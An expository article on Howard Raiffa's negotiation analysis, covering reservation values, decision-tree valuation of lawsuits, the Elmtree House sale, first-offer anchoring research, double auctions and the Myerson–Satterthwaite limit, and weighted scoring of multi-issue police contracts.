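# Negotiation analysis: Raiffa's formal approach to joint gains, bargaining support and judgment

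## What negotiation analysis is and how it differs from game theory

Negotiation analysis is the branch of the decision sciences concerned with advising negotiators and mediators. Howard Raiffa (1924–2016), a mathematician who taught at Harvard, set it out in two books, *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) and *Negotiation Analysis* (2002). An analyst in his tradition helps a client work out what she wants from a deal, what she will do without one, and which agreements would suit both sides better than the current proposal. The tools come from decision analysis, a method for choosing under uncertainty, and from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. The main difference from game theory is that the analyst does not assume a perfectly rational opponent.

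Suppose Ana wants to sell her printing workshop and Ben wants to buy it. If their talks fail, Ana will sell to a dealer who has offered $200,000, and Ben will buy another workshop across town. Each fallback is that party's BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The BATNA determines the party's reservation value, the worst terms the party would accept in a deal. Ana will not accept less than $200,000, and Ben, having compared the two workshops, will not pay more than $240,000. The zone of possible agreement is the range of deals that both prefer to no deal, here any price between those two figures. Ana and Ben both want to agree on a price in the zone, but they are in conflict over which one, because every dollar Ben saves is a dollar Ana loses.

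Ana and Ben can also negotiate the date of the handover. They are close to settling at $220,000 with an immediate handover, which would leave each of them $20,000 better off than no deal. Ana would like to stay three more months to finish her orders, which would be worth $15,000 to her and cost Ben only $5,000. If they postpone the handover and cut the price to $210,000, each ends up $25,000 better off than with no deal. The first agreement is inefficient because the second is better for both. The second is efficient because no change can improve it for one of them without hurting the other.

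Finding such trades is called creating value, and seeking a larger share of the result is called claiming value. The two conflict. Ana has to tell Ben that she needs the time, or they will never find the trade. But once he knows how much it means to her, he can hold out for a price as low as $185,000, at which she does no better than with the dealer. In *Negotiation Analysis Supplement*, the online companion to the 2002 book, Raiffa treats balancing the two as part of the art as well as the science of negotiation.

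### Raiffa's route to negotiation

Raiffa came to the subject late, from pure mathematics. In 1950, as a research assistant at the University of Michigan, he wrote a report for a Navy-funded project on games in which the two players' interests only partly conflict. In half of it, he imagined that two friends could not solve their game and asked him what outcome would be fair. Raiffa told Fienberg, in *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), that the idea came to him during a lecture by a labor arbitrator, and that he jumped up, went back to his study and wrote for hours. He followed the economist Kenneth Arrow's method, listing reasonable conditions for an arbitration scheme and working out what they jointly implied. His examiners accepted the report as his doctoral dissertation.

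At Columbia University, Raiffa and the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce set out to write a fifty-page introduction to game theory. Two years later they had a 500-page book, *Games and Decisions* (1957). Raiffa moved to Harvard the same year, to a joint post in the statistics department and the Business School. He had expected to spend his time with the statisticians, but he was fascinated by the Business School's teaching cases, which described choices faced by real managers. Nearly every case had a competitive element, yet Bell (2016), in *The Legacy of Howard Raiffa*, notes that Raiffa admitted he did not know how to apply his expertise in game theory to them.

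Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, a classicist who had taught himself statistics to teach it, developed decision analysis. A decision analyst lays out the actions open to one person and the uncertain events that may follow each action. The person supplies a probability for every event, using judgment where there are no data, and a value for every outcome. The analyst then calculates which action has the highest expected value. Raiffa drew these problems as branching trees for students with little mathematics, and people called him "Mr. Decision Tree" for a while. His textbook *Decision Analysis* came out in 1968.

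Raiffa began learning about actual bargaining in 1967, when he joined the American team negotiating with the Soviet Union and ten other countries over a joint research institute meant to ease the Cold War. The talks led to the founding of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in 1972. Raiffa's account of the charter talks in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* would also fit the workshop sale. No delegate was completely happy, the delegations traded concessions across issues, and every country preferred the charter to having no agreement. The talks also took skills other than analysis. Raiffa proposed the words "applied systems analysis", which caught on because nobody had a fixed idea of what they meant, and he called this "creative obfuscation". The same approach backfired with the phrase "modern societies", which delayed the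 signing by three months after a specialist at the French foreign ministry asked for a definition.

Raiffa was IIASA's first director until 1975, then returned to Harvard to study what he had been doing. In his short memoir *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) describes the negotiation course he taught there in the late 1970s as a laboratory. Part of each student's grade depended on results in simulated negotiations, which gave students a reason to try hard. The 1982 book grew out of what he saw. Soon afterwards he and Roger Fisher, coauthor of *Getting to Yes*, founded the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School. The 2002 book, with John Richardson and David Metcalfe as contributing authors, began as a revision of the 1982 one, with more attention to deals and less to disputes. The Times Higher Education reviewer considered it in effect a new book.

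### Three kinds of analysis

Raiffa's reservations about game theory depend on a distinction he drew with David Bell, a Harvard colleague, and the psychologist Amos Tversky. Writers on decisions had usually separated "ought" from "is". Their *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988) adds a third category and gives each its own test. Normative analysis deals with how ideally rational people would decide. Analysts choose axioms and derive the consequences, and the test is theoretical adequacy, meaning whether the result is an acceptable idealization of rational choice. Descriptive analysis deals with how people do decide, and the test is whether a model matches the choices they make. Prescriptive analysis deals with how real people, with their anxieties and limited attention, could decide better, and the test is pragmatic value, meaning whether the advice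 helps.

Normative, descriptive and prescriptive researchers treat the axiom of transitivity differently. The axiom requires that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. Most normative theorists adopt it. Descriptive researchers find that people sometimes violate it, perhaps because each comparison draws attention to a different feature, and they try to explain why. Prescriptive analysts use it to help people decide. Bell and his coauthors imagine a Mr. Johnson who cannot choose between A and C because the options differ in too many ways. His adviser invents an option B that Johnson finds easy to compare with both. Johnson prefers A to B and B to C, so if he agrees that his preferences ought to be transitive, he has a reason to take A. A careful adviser then checks whether the first exercise merely talked him into A by looking for an option D that he ranks below C but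 above A, which would give him a reason to take C instead.

An experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues supports that worry. They asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two therapies. Treatment A killed some people immediately but left more alive after five years than treatment B, which killed nobody immediately. Some subjects saw the figures as death rates and others saw them as survival rates. Among those who saw death rates, 61 percent preferred treatment B, compared with 37 percent of those who saw survival rates. Under standard normative theory, the wording should not affect the choice. An adviser has to allow for this effect whenever she asks a client a question, because the wording may be producing the answer.

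Bell and colleagues apply the prescriptive test to decision analysis itself and acknowledge that they know of no trial in which people trained in the method did better in life than an untrained control group. They doubt that the favorable laboratory results will persuade skeptics.

### What game theorists assume, and Mr. X

Game theory is normative in this sense for all players together, since it studies what happens when every player is ideally rational. Raiffa found two of its assumptions too strong for giving advice. The first is mutual rationality, which means that each player reasons faultlessly and expects the others to do the same. The second is common knowledge. In the workshop sale, Ben does not know that Ana's limit is $200,000. A game theorist can model that secret, but only by assuming that both of them know the odds of each possible limit, for instance that every figure from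 $180,000 to $220,000 was equally likely. Each must also know that the other knows this, and so on without end. Real sellers and buyers rarely share such knowledge.

In his 1982 book, Raiffa illustrated the point with a fictional executive, Mr. X, the vice-president of operations at Firm A. Mr. X knows he has a problem, but he is not sure what his options are or whether his rivals, Firms B and C, have noticed it. Even if he knew exactly how they would behave, he could not predict what each firm would earn, and he would not know how to value his own result. Nobody can give him objective probabilities for the other uncertainties he faces. He cannot work out what Mr. Y of Firm B thinks he is thinking, and Mr. Y would find most of his concerns irrelevant. To model the situation as a game, an analyst would need a list of each firm's strategies, a payoff for every combination, and agreed probabilities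 for whatever is hidden, and Mr. X cannot provide even his own part of this information.

### Advising one side on a forecast of the other

Raiffa's alternative is to treat Mr. X as a single decision maker under uncertainty, some of which comes from other people's deliberate choices. The analyst uses evidence about how people behave, including their mistakes, to assign probabilities to those choices, then looks for the action that serves Mr. X best. Raiffa called this approach "asymmetrically prescriptive-descriptive", meaning that it advises Mr. X but describes everyone else realistically.

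Raiffa had already done this once, in the other half of his 1950 report, though he had no name for it. That half dealt with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or double-crosses the other. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both double-cross, while a lone double-crosser gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. In a single round, double-crossing earns more points whatever the other player does. If two perfectly rational players know that there will be exactly twenty rounds, they will double-cross in the last, because it cannot affect any later round, and therefore in the nineteenth, and so on back to the first. Each finishes with 20 points, when steady cooperation would have earned each of them 60.

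Laboratory subjects do not play like that. Raiffa told Fienberg that most analytically inclined players start by cooperating and double-cross each other towards the end, though nobody can be sure in which round. So he assigned his own probabilities to how others might play and looked for the best reply. In the simplest forecast, the opponent cooperates until he is double-crossed, and double-crosses in round 18 in any case. A client who double-crosses from the start collects 5 points once and 1 point nineteen times, 24 in all. A client who cooperates for sixteen rounds and double-crosses from the seventeenth collects 56. The best plan depends on the forecast, though. If the opponent double-crosses from round 10 instead, the second plan earns 31 points, which is more than 24 but well short of the 40 a client would earn by double-crossing from round 9. Raiffa therefore spread his probabilities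 over many patterns of play.

Raiffa still used game theory. He thought it could clarify a practitioner's thinking, almost as a set of fables. From the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a practitioner can learn that two people who each act sensibly can both do badly. Game theory also helps in designing procedures such as auctions, though he added that such uses were not common. The 2002 book has a tutorial chapter on eleven games, including the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Raiffa analyzes it twice, once for the equilibrium between rational players and once as advice to a single player facing a real person, who may well turn down an insulting offer. He also applied the theory of strictly opposed players to cases where a negotiator knows her own payoffs and almost nothing about the other side's. She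 can work out the best result she can guarantee herself whatever the other side does, and start her thinking from there.

### Sebenius's description of the field

Sebenius (1992) reviewed work of this kind in *Negotiation Analysis*, an article published ten years before Raiffa's book of the same title. He describes a field whose members try to give useful advice to negotiators and third parties. They begin with the parties' interests, which he distinguishes from the issues under negotiation and the positions the parties take on them. In the workshop sale, the handover date is an issue and "three more months" is Ana's position. Her interest is in finishing her orders, which Ben might also serve by lending her a press. Analysts then look at each side's alternatives to an agreement and at how to handle the tension between creating and claiming value.

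Negotiation analysis differs most sharply from game theory in what the analyst tries to calculate. A game theorist looks for an equilibrium, ideally a unique one, that rational players would reach. Sebenius's analysts mostly leave that aside and ask how a given move would change the parties' perceptions of the zone of possible agreement and the client's own estimate of the likely outcomes. Suppose Ana visits a second dealer, gets an offer of $215,000 and shows Ben the letter. The zone for an immediate handover, which ran from $200,000 to $240,000, now starts at $215,000. Ana can expect a better price if they settle, but the narrower zone also makes it somewhat more likely that they won't. Her adviser has to weigh these two effects against each other, but doesn't compute a price that the two must reach.

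Ana visited the second dealer outside the talks with Ben, and moves like this became more prominent as the field grew. In *Negotiation Analysis: Between Decisions and Games*, Sebenius (2007) extends his earlier account to include moves that a party makes "away from the table" to change the negotiation itself, and the design of negotiations to make good outcomes more likely.

### Analysis of negotiations and analysis for negotiations

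Many scholars of bargaining, such as historians and political scientists, reconstruct a past negotiation, perhaps compare it with an idealized game, and try to explain why the parties acted as they did. Raiffa calls this analysis *of* negotiations and contrasts it with analysis *for* negotiations, which helps disputants, mediators and arbitrators with a particular unresolved problem. Some analysis for negotiations supplies background facts, as when IIASA's scientists modeled acid rain for European governments negotiating how to control it. The rest helps a party or a mediator choose what to do before, during and after the talks by identifying the alternatives, the uncertainties (including the other side's values and likely actions), and the decisions that can wait for more information.

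Some scholars think it presumptuous to advise diplomats before anyone properly understands how diplomacy works. Raiffa agrees that good advice should rest on good description, but he argues that the work of understanding never ends, so advisers cannot wait for it to be finished. He adds that researchers often learn what they should describe by trying to give advice.

At IIASA he met a different objection. Many of his colleagues held that an international institute should not help one party at another's expense, as one-sided advice seems to do. Raiffa shared that ideal, but he argued that negotiators often settle on agreements they could have improved for everyone. Where such joint gains exist, advice to one side can be surprisingly cooperative, because the client does better by attending to what the other side needs. Ana, for example, gains by noticing how little the delay costs Ben. She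 and Ben still compete over price, and an adviser who works only for her will still want her to win on that issue.

The 2002 book is less one-sided than the label "asymmetric" suggests. In four chapters, Raiffa assumes that both parties tell each other the whole truth and works out what they could achieve together. He calls this ideal full, open, truthful exchange. He later returns to advising one negotiator who faces a less candid or openly hostile counterpart. Raiffa writes that he was surprised by how often people come close to the ideal when they are making deals, as opposed to settling disputes.

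## Deciding when to walk away and bargaining over one issue

Before meeting the other side, a negotiator can work out when she should walk away. Raiffa observed in *The Art and Science of Negotiation* that people usually do this very poorly. The negotiator has to judge how she would fare if talks failed, which is often itself a complicated decision under uncertainty.

### From a fallback to a reservation value

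A party's reservation value need not equal the price of its BATNA. In an article excerpted by Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010) in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting*, the law professor Russell Korobkin imagines that Esau wants to buy Jacob's catering business but could buy another caterer for $190,000. If the two businesses are identical, Esau should pay Jacob up to $190,000. If he would pay $10,000 extra for Jacob's because it is closer to home, his limit is $200,000. If he prefers the other business by the same amount, his limit is $180,000. He has to put a price on every difference between the deal and the fallback, including differences that have no market price of their own.

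Esau can also improve his limit by searching harder, as Ana did when she visited a second dealer. If he calls caterers who have not advertised and finds a similar company for $175,000, that becomes his limit. Asking around about Jacob's other offers instead helps him estimate where the zone begins. Guesses about Jacob's personality should not affect Esau's limit. The Program on Negotiation's *Reservation Price* warns that negotiators who expect a competitive counterpart may lower their own limit for no good reason, because people often misjudge counterparts before meeting them.

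Some parties cannot walk away for good. A city has to sign a contract with its police eventually, whatever the union asks. Raiffa thinks a negotiator in that position may still want a floor that holds only for the day. If she can't get that much, she breaks off until next week.

### A lawsuit as a gamble with a price

A plaintiff who refuses to settle a lawsuit faces a trial with an uncertain outcome. Suppose each side would pay its own trial costs of $50,000. The plaintiff's lawyer draws a decision tree. The first fork is the verdict, and he gives her a 60 percent chance of winning. If she wins, the second fork is the size of the award, which is equally likely to be $100,000, $250,000 or $550,000. Working back from the ends of the tree, he averages the awards to value a win at $300,000, then takes 60 percent of that to value the trial at $180,000. After costs, she can expect $130,000. If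 she cares only about the average result, she should accept any settlement of at least that much.

The defendant's lawyer draws the same tree but gives the plaintiff only a 40 percent chance of winning. The defendant would then lose $120,000 on average and spend $50,000 on the trial, so he should pay up to $170,000 to settle. The zone runs from $130,000 to $170,000.

Settling would save the two sides $100,000 in combined costs, so the zone of possible agreement would be $100,000 wide if they agreed on the odds. Their optimism puts their estimates of the plaintiff's chances 20 percentage points apart, which on a $300,000 award narrows the zone by $60,000, to $40,000. If the plaintiff's lawyer put her chances at 80 percent, her minimum would rise to $190,000, more than the defendant will pay. They could not settle because the difference between their forecasts would be worth $120,000, which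 exceeds the costs they could save. With these figures, the two sides can settle only if their estimates of her chances differ by no more than about 33 percentage points.

*Settlement* (Daughety, 1997), a survey of economists' models of pretrial bargaining, credits Steven Shavell with showing in 1982 that differing forecasts of this kind can send a case to trial. Shavell treated each litigant as playing against chance. In later models the litigants respond to each other, and their forecasts often differ because one of them knows more. For instance, a company that copied an inventor's tool has a better idea than she does of the profits a court might find.

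Daughety also notes that court costs encourage settlement only while the parties can still avoid them. Suppose that in the 60 percent case each side has already spent $30,000 of its $50,000. The plaintiff's minimum is now $160,000, which is her expected award of $180,000 less the $20,000 she has yet to spend. The defendant's maximum has fallen to $140,000. The case could have settled before the trial but now cannot, unless something in court has brought the two sides' forecasts closer together. A plaintiff with only a 10 percent chance of winning would expect an award of $30,000 and costs of $50,000. Her best alternative is to drop the suit, and a defendant who knows this need not pay her anything.

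The reservation value is only as accurate as the probability used to calculate it, and litigants tend to be optimistic. Korobkin cites research on an "egocentric bias" that leads each side to read the same facts in its own favor. Using a decision tree doesn't correct this bias, since the lawyer supplies the odds. If his 80 percent is too high, the plaintiff will turn down $170,000 to gamble on something worth less, and she will be more confident in doing so because of the calculation.

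### What risk aversion does to the limit

Most individual plaintiffs would not treat a gamble worth $130,000 on average as equal to $130,000 in the bank. Decision analysts measure the difference by asking the client to compare sure amounts with an imaginary lottery ticket. The ticket pays either the best result in the tree, here $500,000 after costs, or the worst, a loss of $50,000. For each result in between, the analyst asks what chance of winning would make the ticket as attractive as having that amount for certain. Suppose the plaintiff gives these answers:

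| Result of the trial | Probability | Plaintiff's net result | Chance of winning that makes the ticket equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loses | 40% | −$50,000 | 0% |
| She wins $100,000 | 20% | $50,000 | 35% |
| She wins $250,000 | 20% | $200,000 | 65% |
| She wins $550,000 | 20% | $500,000 | 100% |

The analyst replaces each result with its equivalent ticket. The trial then amounts to a single ticket with a 40 percent chance of winning (20 percent of 35, plus 20 percent of 65, plus 20 percent of 100). He asks how much she would take for that ticket. If she says $70,000, that is her reservation value, and the zone widens to between $70,000 and $170,000. The method assumes that she would really accept each swap and that her answers do not depend on how he words the questions.

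Risk aversion therefore makes settlement easier but weakens the party who feels it. An insurance company with thousands of cases can value each one at close to its average outcome, while a lone plaintiff has more to fear from a bad verdict. A frightened individual defendant would likewise pay more than $170,000. Korobkin adds that litigants seem to be more risk averse when they are less sure of their forecasts, so doubt tends to widen the bargaining zone. Other feelings narrow it. A plaintiff who wants a jury to publicly recognize what was done to her may demand more than the trial's expected value. That reason belongs in the analysis, provided she has thought about what the recognition is worth to her.

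Raiffa teaches the method with a liability case, the Sorensen Chevrolet file, in which he analyzes the trial separately for the defendant, the defendant's insurance company and the plaintiff, Deborah. Their limits may differ even though they face the same court.

### Elmtree House

A seller who knows the lowest price she will accept still has to decide what to ask for. Raiffa's main case of bargaining over a single price is Elmtree House, a halfway house near Boston for young people leaving mental institutions. A developer, Mr. Wilson, wanted the site for a larger project and asked whether the governing board would sell. Steve, a board member, handled the negotiation.

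Steve first learned that the property would bring only about $125,000 on the open market. Elmtree House did not have to sell, so he did not treat that figure as his floor. He found two places it could move to. A house in Medford was better than the present one, and he would need $220,000 to buy it, move, make repairs and allow something for risk. A house in Allston was much better than either and would take $275,000. He set his reservation value at $220,000 and hoped to get enough for Allston. He could only guess at Wilson's ceiling, which depended on the developer's plans and the other lots he was assembling. Steve chose a target of $350,000.

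At the first meeting, Wilson asked for the lowest price Elmtree House would accept, and Steve asked in return for the highest price Wilson would pay. Wilson eventually offered $125,000 and supported it with sale prices from the neighborhood. Steve immediately answered that only about $600,000 could justify the trouble of moving. He had chosen that number so that the midpoint between the two offers would be slightly above his target.

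| Wilson offers | Steve asks |
|---|---|
| $125,000 | $600,000 |
| $250,000 | $475,000 |
| $275,000 | $425,000 |
| $290,000 | $400,000 |
| $300,000 ("final") | $350,000 |

When Wilson doubled his offer to $250,000, Steve let slip that he was pleased. He regretted this because Wilson could now tell that the new figure was at least in the right region. After that, Wilson's increases shrank from $25,000 to $15,000 to $10,000. A seller who sees this pattern will guess that the buyer is close to his limit, so a buyer who wants to give that impression will shrink his increases even if he could pay more.

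At $300,000 Steve could already afford Allston. Asking for more would risk a good deal for the sake of extras, and he worried that Wilson might lose interest if one of Wilson's other purchases fell through. He had his lawyer prepare the Allston purchase and asked the director what more money would do for the house. Then he told Wilson that the board was divided, which was true, and suggested that Wilson do some free repair work on the new building. Wilson refused because his firm did not make such side deals. Steve then asked for a $40,000 gift to the fund for needy residents, and they agreed on $25,000. The gift allowed Wilson to go above his last offer without admitting that it had not been final. For legal reasons, Wilson's company ended up paying a straight $325,000.

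Steve finished $105,000 above his floor. It is harder to judge whether he did well, because he never learned the most Wilson would have paid. Preparation gave him the floor and kept him from treating the market price as a guide, but the face-saving gift was improvised, and no calculation would have produced it.

### The Streaker and the midpoint

Raiffa had many pairs of students bargain over the same thing, because one sale doesn't show how much of the result is due to skill and how much to luck. In the Streaker exercise, they haggle over a used car. Every seller receives the same confidential minimum price and every buyer the same confidential maximum, which is well above the minimum, so any difference in price between pairs comes from the bargaining.

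The prices varied a good deal. The best predictor was the midpoint between the first two offers, as long as it lay inside the zone of possible agreement. When it lay outside, one side had to make much larger concessions than the other, and Raiffa could not predict the final price. Elmtree House fits the rule loosely. The midpoint of $125,000 and $600,000 is $362,500, and the parties settled $37,500 below it.

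Other teachers get the same spread. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Appleton v. Baker*, neighbors bargain over half a building lot with a bargaining zone from $5,000 to $20,000, and sale prices differ widely between pairs. In *Settle for More or Less*, a teaching note for a simulation from the early 2000s, Aaron (2024) reports that the simulation has always produced widely scattered results. Aaron uses it partly to teach that a negotiator with a terrible fallback can still aim high, since the other side may not know how bad that fallback is.

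In a passage that Folberg and colleagues reprint, G. Richard Shell says he thinks a negotiator who concentrates on her bottom line begins to measure success by it, feels satisfied as soon as an offer clears it, and so tends to settle just above it. He recommends that she know her limit but focus on an ambitious goal that she can justify. Steve's $350,000 was such a goal. However, Folberg and colleagues report Korobkin's conclusion that high aspirations may bring better terms but also more deadlocks, and more disappointment with deals that fall short of the goal. Shell's comparison of results "over a lifetime" therefore has to include the deals that an ambitious negotiator loses.

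### Who should make the first offer

If opening offers fix the midpoint, a negotiator has good reason to think about hers. A negotiation course on MIT OpenCourseWare includes the Streaker in its first session, under the heading "Anchoring and First Offers". Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just heard, even if the number is arbitrary.

Raiffa suggested in 1982 that a negotiator who knows little about the other side's limit may do better to let them open, since she might otherwise propose a price that they would happily have beaten. If she does open, she should not make an offer so reasonable that it gives away most of the zone of agreement. If the other side opens with an extreme offer, she should not discuss it, because discussion makes it the starting point for the rest of the bargaining. She should either break off until they return with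 a better offer or quickly name her own figure, as Steve did with his $600,000.

Later experiments have mostly favored going first. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler (2001) had students negotiate simulated sales and found that whichever side made the first offer, buyer or seller, tended to get the better price. The advantage disappeared when they told the recipient to think about the other side's alternatives or about her own target. This result supports the order in which Steve prepared. He had investigated the neighborhood and chosen his target before he heard Wilson's $125,000, so he had something else to focus on.

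Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie (2006) pooled experiments on negotiation and found a correlation of about 0.5 between the opening figure and the final outcome, which is large for this kind of research. The effect was weaker for experienced negotiators and those with more information. In many of these experiments the researchers set the opening figure themselves, which makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because sellers who expect to do well both open high and bargain hard. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a classic experiment on anchoring in general with 36 samples of participants. People estimated quantities such as the height of Mount Everest after seeing a number that was far too high or far too low, and the effect was larger than in the original study. The participants weren't bargaining, so the result supports the psychology behind the advice more than the advice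 itself.

In a more recent meta-analysis, Hannes Petrowsky and colleagues also found that the side that goes first has an advantage on average, and that more ambitious first offers win better terms. But ambitious first offers also led to more deadlocks and left the other side feeling worse about the negotiation. Studies that average only the prices of completed deals leave out the deadlocks, so they overstate the value of an extreme opening. On the whole the evidence suggests that a negotiator who has done her research should open first, with a figure she can defend. Raiffa's exception for the ignorant negotiator remains sensible, because someone who doesn't know the other side's limit may open well short of it and pull the price against herself.

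### Sealed bids instead of haggling

All this posturing takes time and sometimes prevents deals that would have suited both sides. An obvious remedy is to skip it by using a double auction, in which the seller and the buyer each write down a price and reveal them together. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade halfway between the two. Otherwise they don't trade. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analyzed this procedure in 1983.

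Suppose the seller's reservation value is c and the buyer's is v. Each knows only their own value and knows that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If both reported their values truthfully, they would trade whenever v exceeded c. The gain from a trade is v − c, and the average gain over all possible pairs, counting those who don't trade as zero, would be 1/6.

Honesty does not last, however. Against an honest seller, a buyer who values the item at 0.9 and bids 0.9 earns 0.2025 on average. If he bids 0.6, he trades less often but pays much less, and he earns 0.27. Sellers have the same reason to ask for more than c. Chatterjee and Samuelson found a pair of rules that are best replies to each other:

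- the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12;
- the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's rule, suppose the seller follows hers. Her asks then lie evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who bids b within that range trades with probability (3/2)(b − 1/4) and pays 3b/4 + 1/16 on average when he does. His expected profit is

(3/2)(b − 1/4)(v − 3b/4 − 1/16).

A higher bid raises the chance of a trade and also raises the price, and the two effects balance at b = 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's calculation has the same form. (A buyer with v below 1/4 cannot trade profitably at any price the seller would ask, so the rule matters only above that point. Similarly, a seller with c above 3/4 never trades.)

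With these rules the bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48, the seller asks about 0.52, and they lose a trade worth 0.2. Expected gains fall from 1/6 to 9/64, a loss of about 16 percent. A much larger share of deals is lost, since half of all possible pairs ought to trade and only 9 in 32 do, but the missing trades are the ones with the least to gain.

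Raiffa's outline of the chapter presents this as a small paradox: the more others lie, the more a negotiator gains by being honest, and vice versa. The buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.60 against an honest seller but about 0.68 against one who exaggerates, because a low bid is less likely to meet the exaggerated asking price. Students therefore learn to shade their bids when their classmates start out honest, and to stop when their classmates exaggerate heavily.

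### The limit on any procedure

One might hope to design something better. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no procedure can achieve every worthwhile trade. In their model, the buyer's and seller's values are independent of each other, each party knows only his or her own, and both know the odds from which the values come. Both care only about their average monetary gain. The ranges of possible values overlap, so the parties cannot be sure in advance that a deal exists. Under those conditions no procedure can meet four requirements together:

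- the parties trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does;
- neither can gain by misrepresenting a value, given that the other is truthful;
- neither expects to lose by taking part, whatever his or her value;
- no outsider puts in money.

The failure of one scheme helps to explain why. Both parties report their values, v for the buyer and c for the seller. If v is higher, they trade, and the buyer pays c while the seller receives v. Neither can improve the price by lying, since each price depends only on the other's report, so both may as well tell the truth and every worthwhile trade takes place. But someone has to supply the difference between v and c, which averages 1/6 and equals the entire gain from trade. The organizer cannot recover it with an entry fee, because a buyer who values the item at almost nothing will hardly ever trade and would refuse to pay.

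For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure can achieve an expected joint gain above 9/64 without outside money, and the Chatterjee–Samuelson rules reach that limit. A fixed price of 1/2, which each side accepts or refuses, would give neither side a reason to misstate its value but would yield only 1/8.

The theorem's conclusion can fail when its conditions are not met. For example, if every seller would accept 0.4 and every buyer would pay 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 lets every pair trade at a gain. The theorem also does not apply directly to the lawsuit, where the two sides disagree about the same uncertain verdict. In other negotiations, this kind of difference can become the basis of a deal.

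### Why Raiffa still preferred to haggle

Raiffa concluded from the double auction that "good old-fashioned haggling might be better". His reason was descriptive. He found that informal bargaining was surprisingly efficient in practice and that people with sealed bids outsmart themselves. A student who shades her bid too far has no second chance, even if the two bids miss by a dollar. A haggler who has asked too much can see the buyer's disappointment and lower the price. People talking to each other may also reveal more than a game theorist's ideal player would. Raiffa could not have meant that perfectly rational hagglers escape the theorem, because haggling is also a procedure and the 9/64 limit applies to it too.

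Laboratory evidence supports him on this point. Kathleen Valley, Leigh Thompson and colleagues (2002) let some pairs talk before submitting their bids in a double auction. These pairs captured more of the available gains than pairs who bid without talking, and more than rational players could in theory, often because they had agreed on a single price that both then bid.

Evidence from real markets is less encouraging. Larsen (2014), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 bargaining sequences in the American wholesale used-car trade. An auction house first takes ascending bids on each car, with a secret minimum price. If the bidding falls short, the seller and the highest bidder bargain by alternating offers. Larsen used the bids and offers to estimate how much each side valued the cars. In over half of the failed negotiations, the buyer valued the car more than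 the seller did, and these failures lost between 12 and 23 percent of the possible gains.

Larsen also calculated the best result that the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit allowed in this market and found it close to full efficiency. The fact that each side kept its valuation secret therefore explains only a small part of the loss, and most of it came from how the dealers bargained. The dealers are experienced, but they bargain through the auction house, which carries their offers back and forth. Larsen's figures do not show whether they would lose fewer sales if they talked directly, as Valley's students did.

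## Listing the issues and scoring possible agreements

The used-car dealers in Larsen's study had only a price to settle, so each could state a limit in dollars. A city and its police union have to settle pay, staffing, discipline and vacations in one contract. The union may prefer a smaller raise with better staffing to a larger raise without it, and it has to compare such packages to recognize a good offer. Raiffa's method is to score every possible contract.

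Raiffa taught the method with AMPO versus City, a simulated contract dispute between a city and its police union, the Associated Metropolitan Police Officers. The case closes the chapter on preparation in the 2002 book. He has negotiators prepare alone, then with the other side, then alone again.

### From positions to a template

Working alone, a negotiator lists her side's interests, resources and fallback, and gathers what she can about the other side. For instance, if the police union AMPO demands two officers in every patrol car because its members fear being alone at night, putting two officers in only the night cars might satisfy them at a much lower cost to the city.

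The two sides then meet, discuss their interests and draw up a template that lists the issues they have to settle and the possible resolutions of each. Raiffa suggests that a joint subcommittee can draft it. Listing a resolution does not commit either side to it, so the city can allow a 6 percent raise on the template without offering one. Neither side reveals how much it cares about any item. But the parties cannot easily trade an issue that nobody has listed, and they may start bargaining over the template itself.

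A simplified template for the police contract, with invented terms, might have four issues and three possible resolutions of each. Even this allows 81 different contracts. The table also shows the union's points, which the union would keep private.

| Issue | Worst for the union | Middle | Best for the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise | 2 percent: 0 | 4 percent: 24 | 6 percent: 40 |
| Cars with two officers | 20 percent: 0 | 50 percent: 18 | 80 percent: 30 |
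| Suspended officers | Dismissed: 0 | Reinstated without back pay: 16 | Reinstated with back pay: 20 |
| Vacation for new officers | 2 weeks: 0 | 3 weeks: 6 | 4 weeks: 10 |

### Turning preferences into points

Raiffa has negotiators rank the possible resolutions of each issue, then judge roughly which issues matter more, and only then assign numbers.

On each issue, the union's negotiators score the worst resolution 0, the best 100, and the others in between. Their members care more about increasing the raise from 2 to 4 percent, which covers inflation, than from 4 to 6 percent, so a 4 percent raise scores 60 instead of 50.

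To weight the issues, the negotiators imagine the worst contract on the template, with a 2 percent raise, two officers in only 20 percent of cars, the suspended officers dismissed and two weeks of vacation. They then ask which single issue they would most want to move from its worst resolution to its best. They choose pay and rate that swing at 100. They rate the swing on patrol cars at 75, the one on the suspended officers at 50 and the one on vacation at 25. The ratings add up to 250, so they divide each by 2.5 to get weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10, which total 100. A 4 percent raise therefore earns 60 percent of pay's 40 points, or 24.

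In general, if vᵢ is the value of the chosen resolution of issue i on a scale from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight of that issue, the score of a contract is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

One possible contract, A, has a 4 percent raise, two officers in 80 percent of cars, reinstatement of the suspended officers without back pay and two weeks of vacation, and scores 24 + 30 + 16 + 0 = 70. Another, B, has a 6 percent raise, two officers in half the cars, dismissal of the suspended officers and three weeks of vacation, and scores 40 + 18 + 0 + 6 = 64. The union should prefer A, although a negotiator who thought mainly about pay might have taken B.

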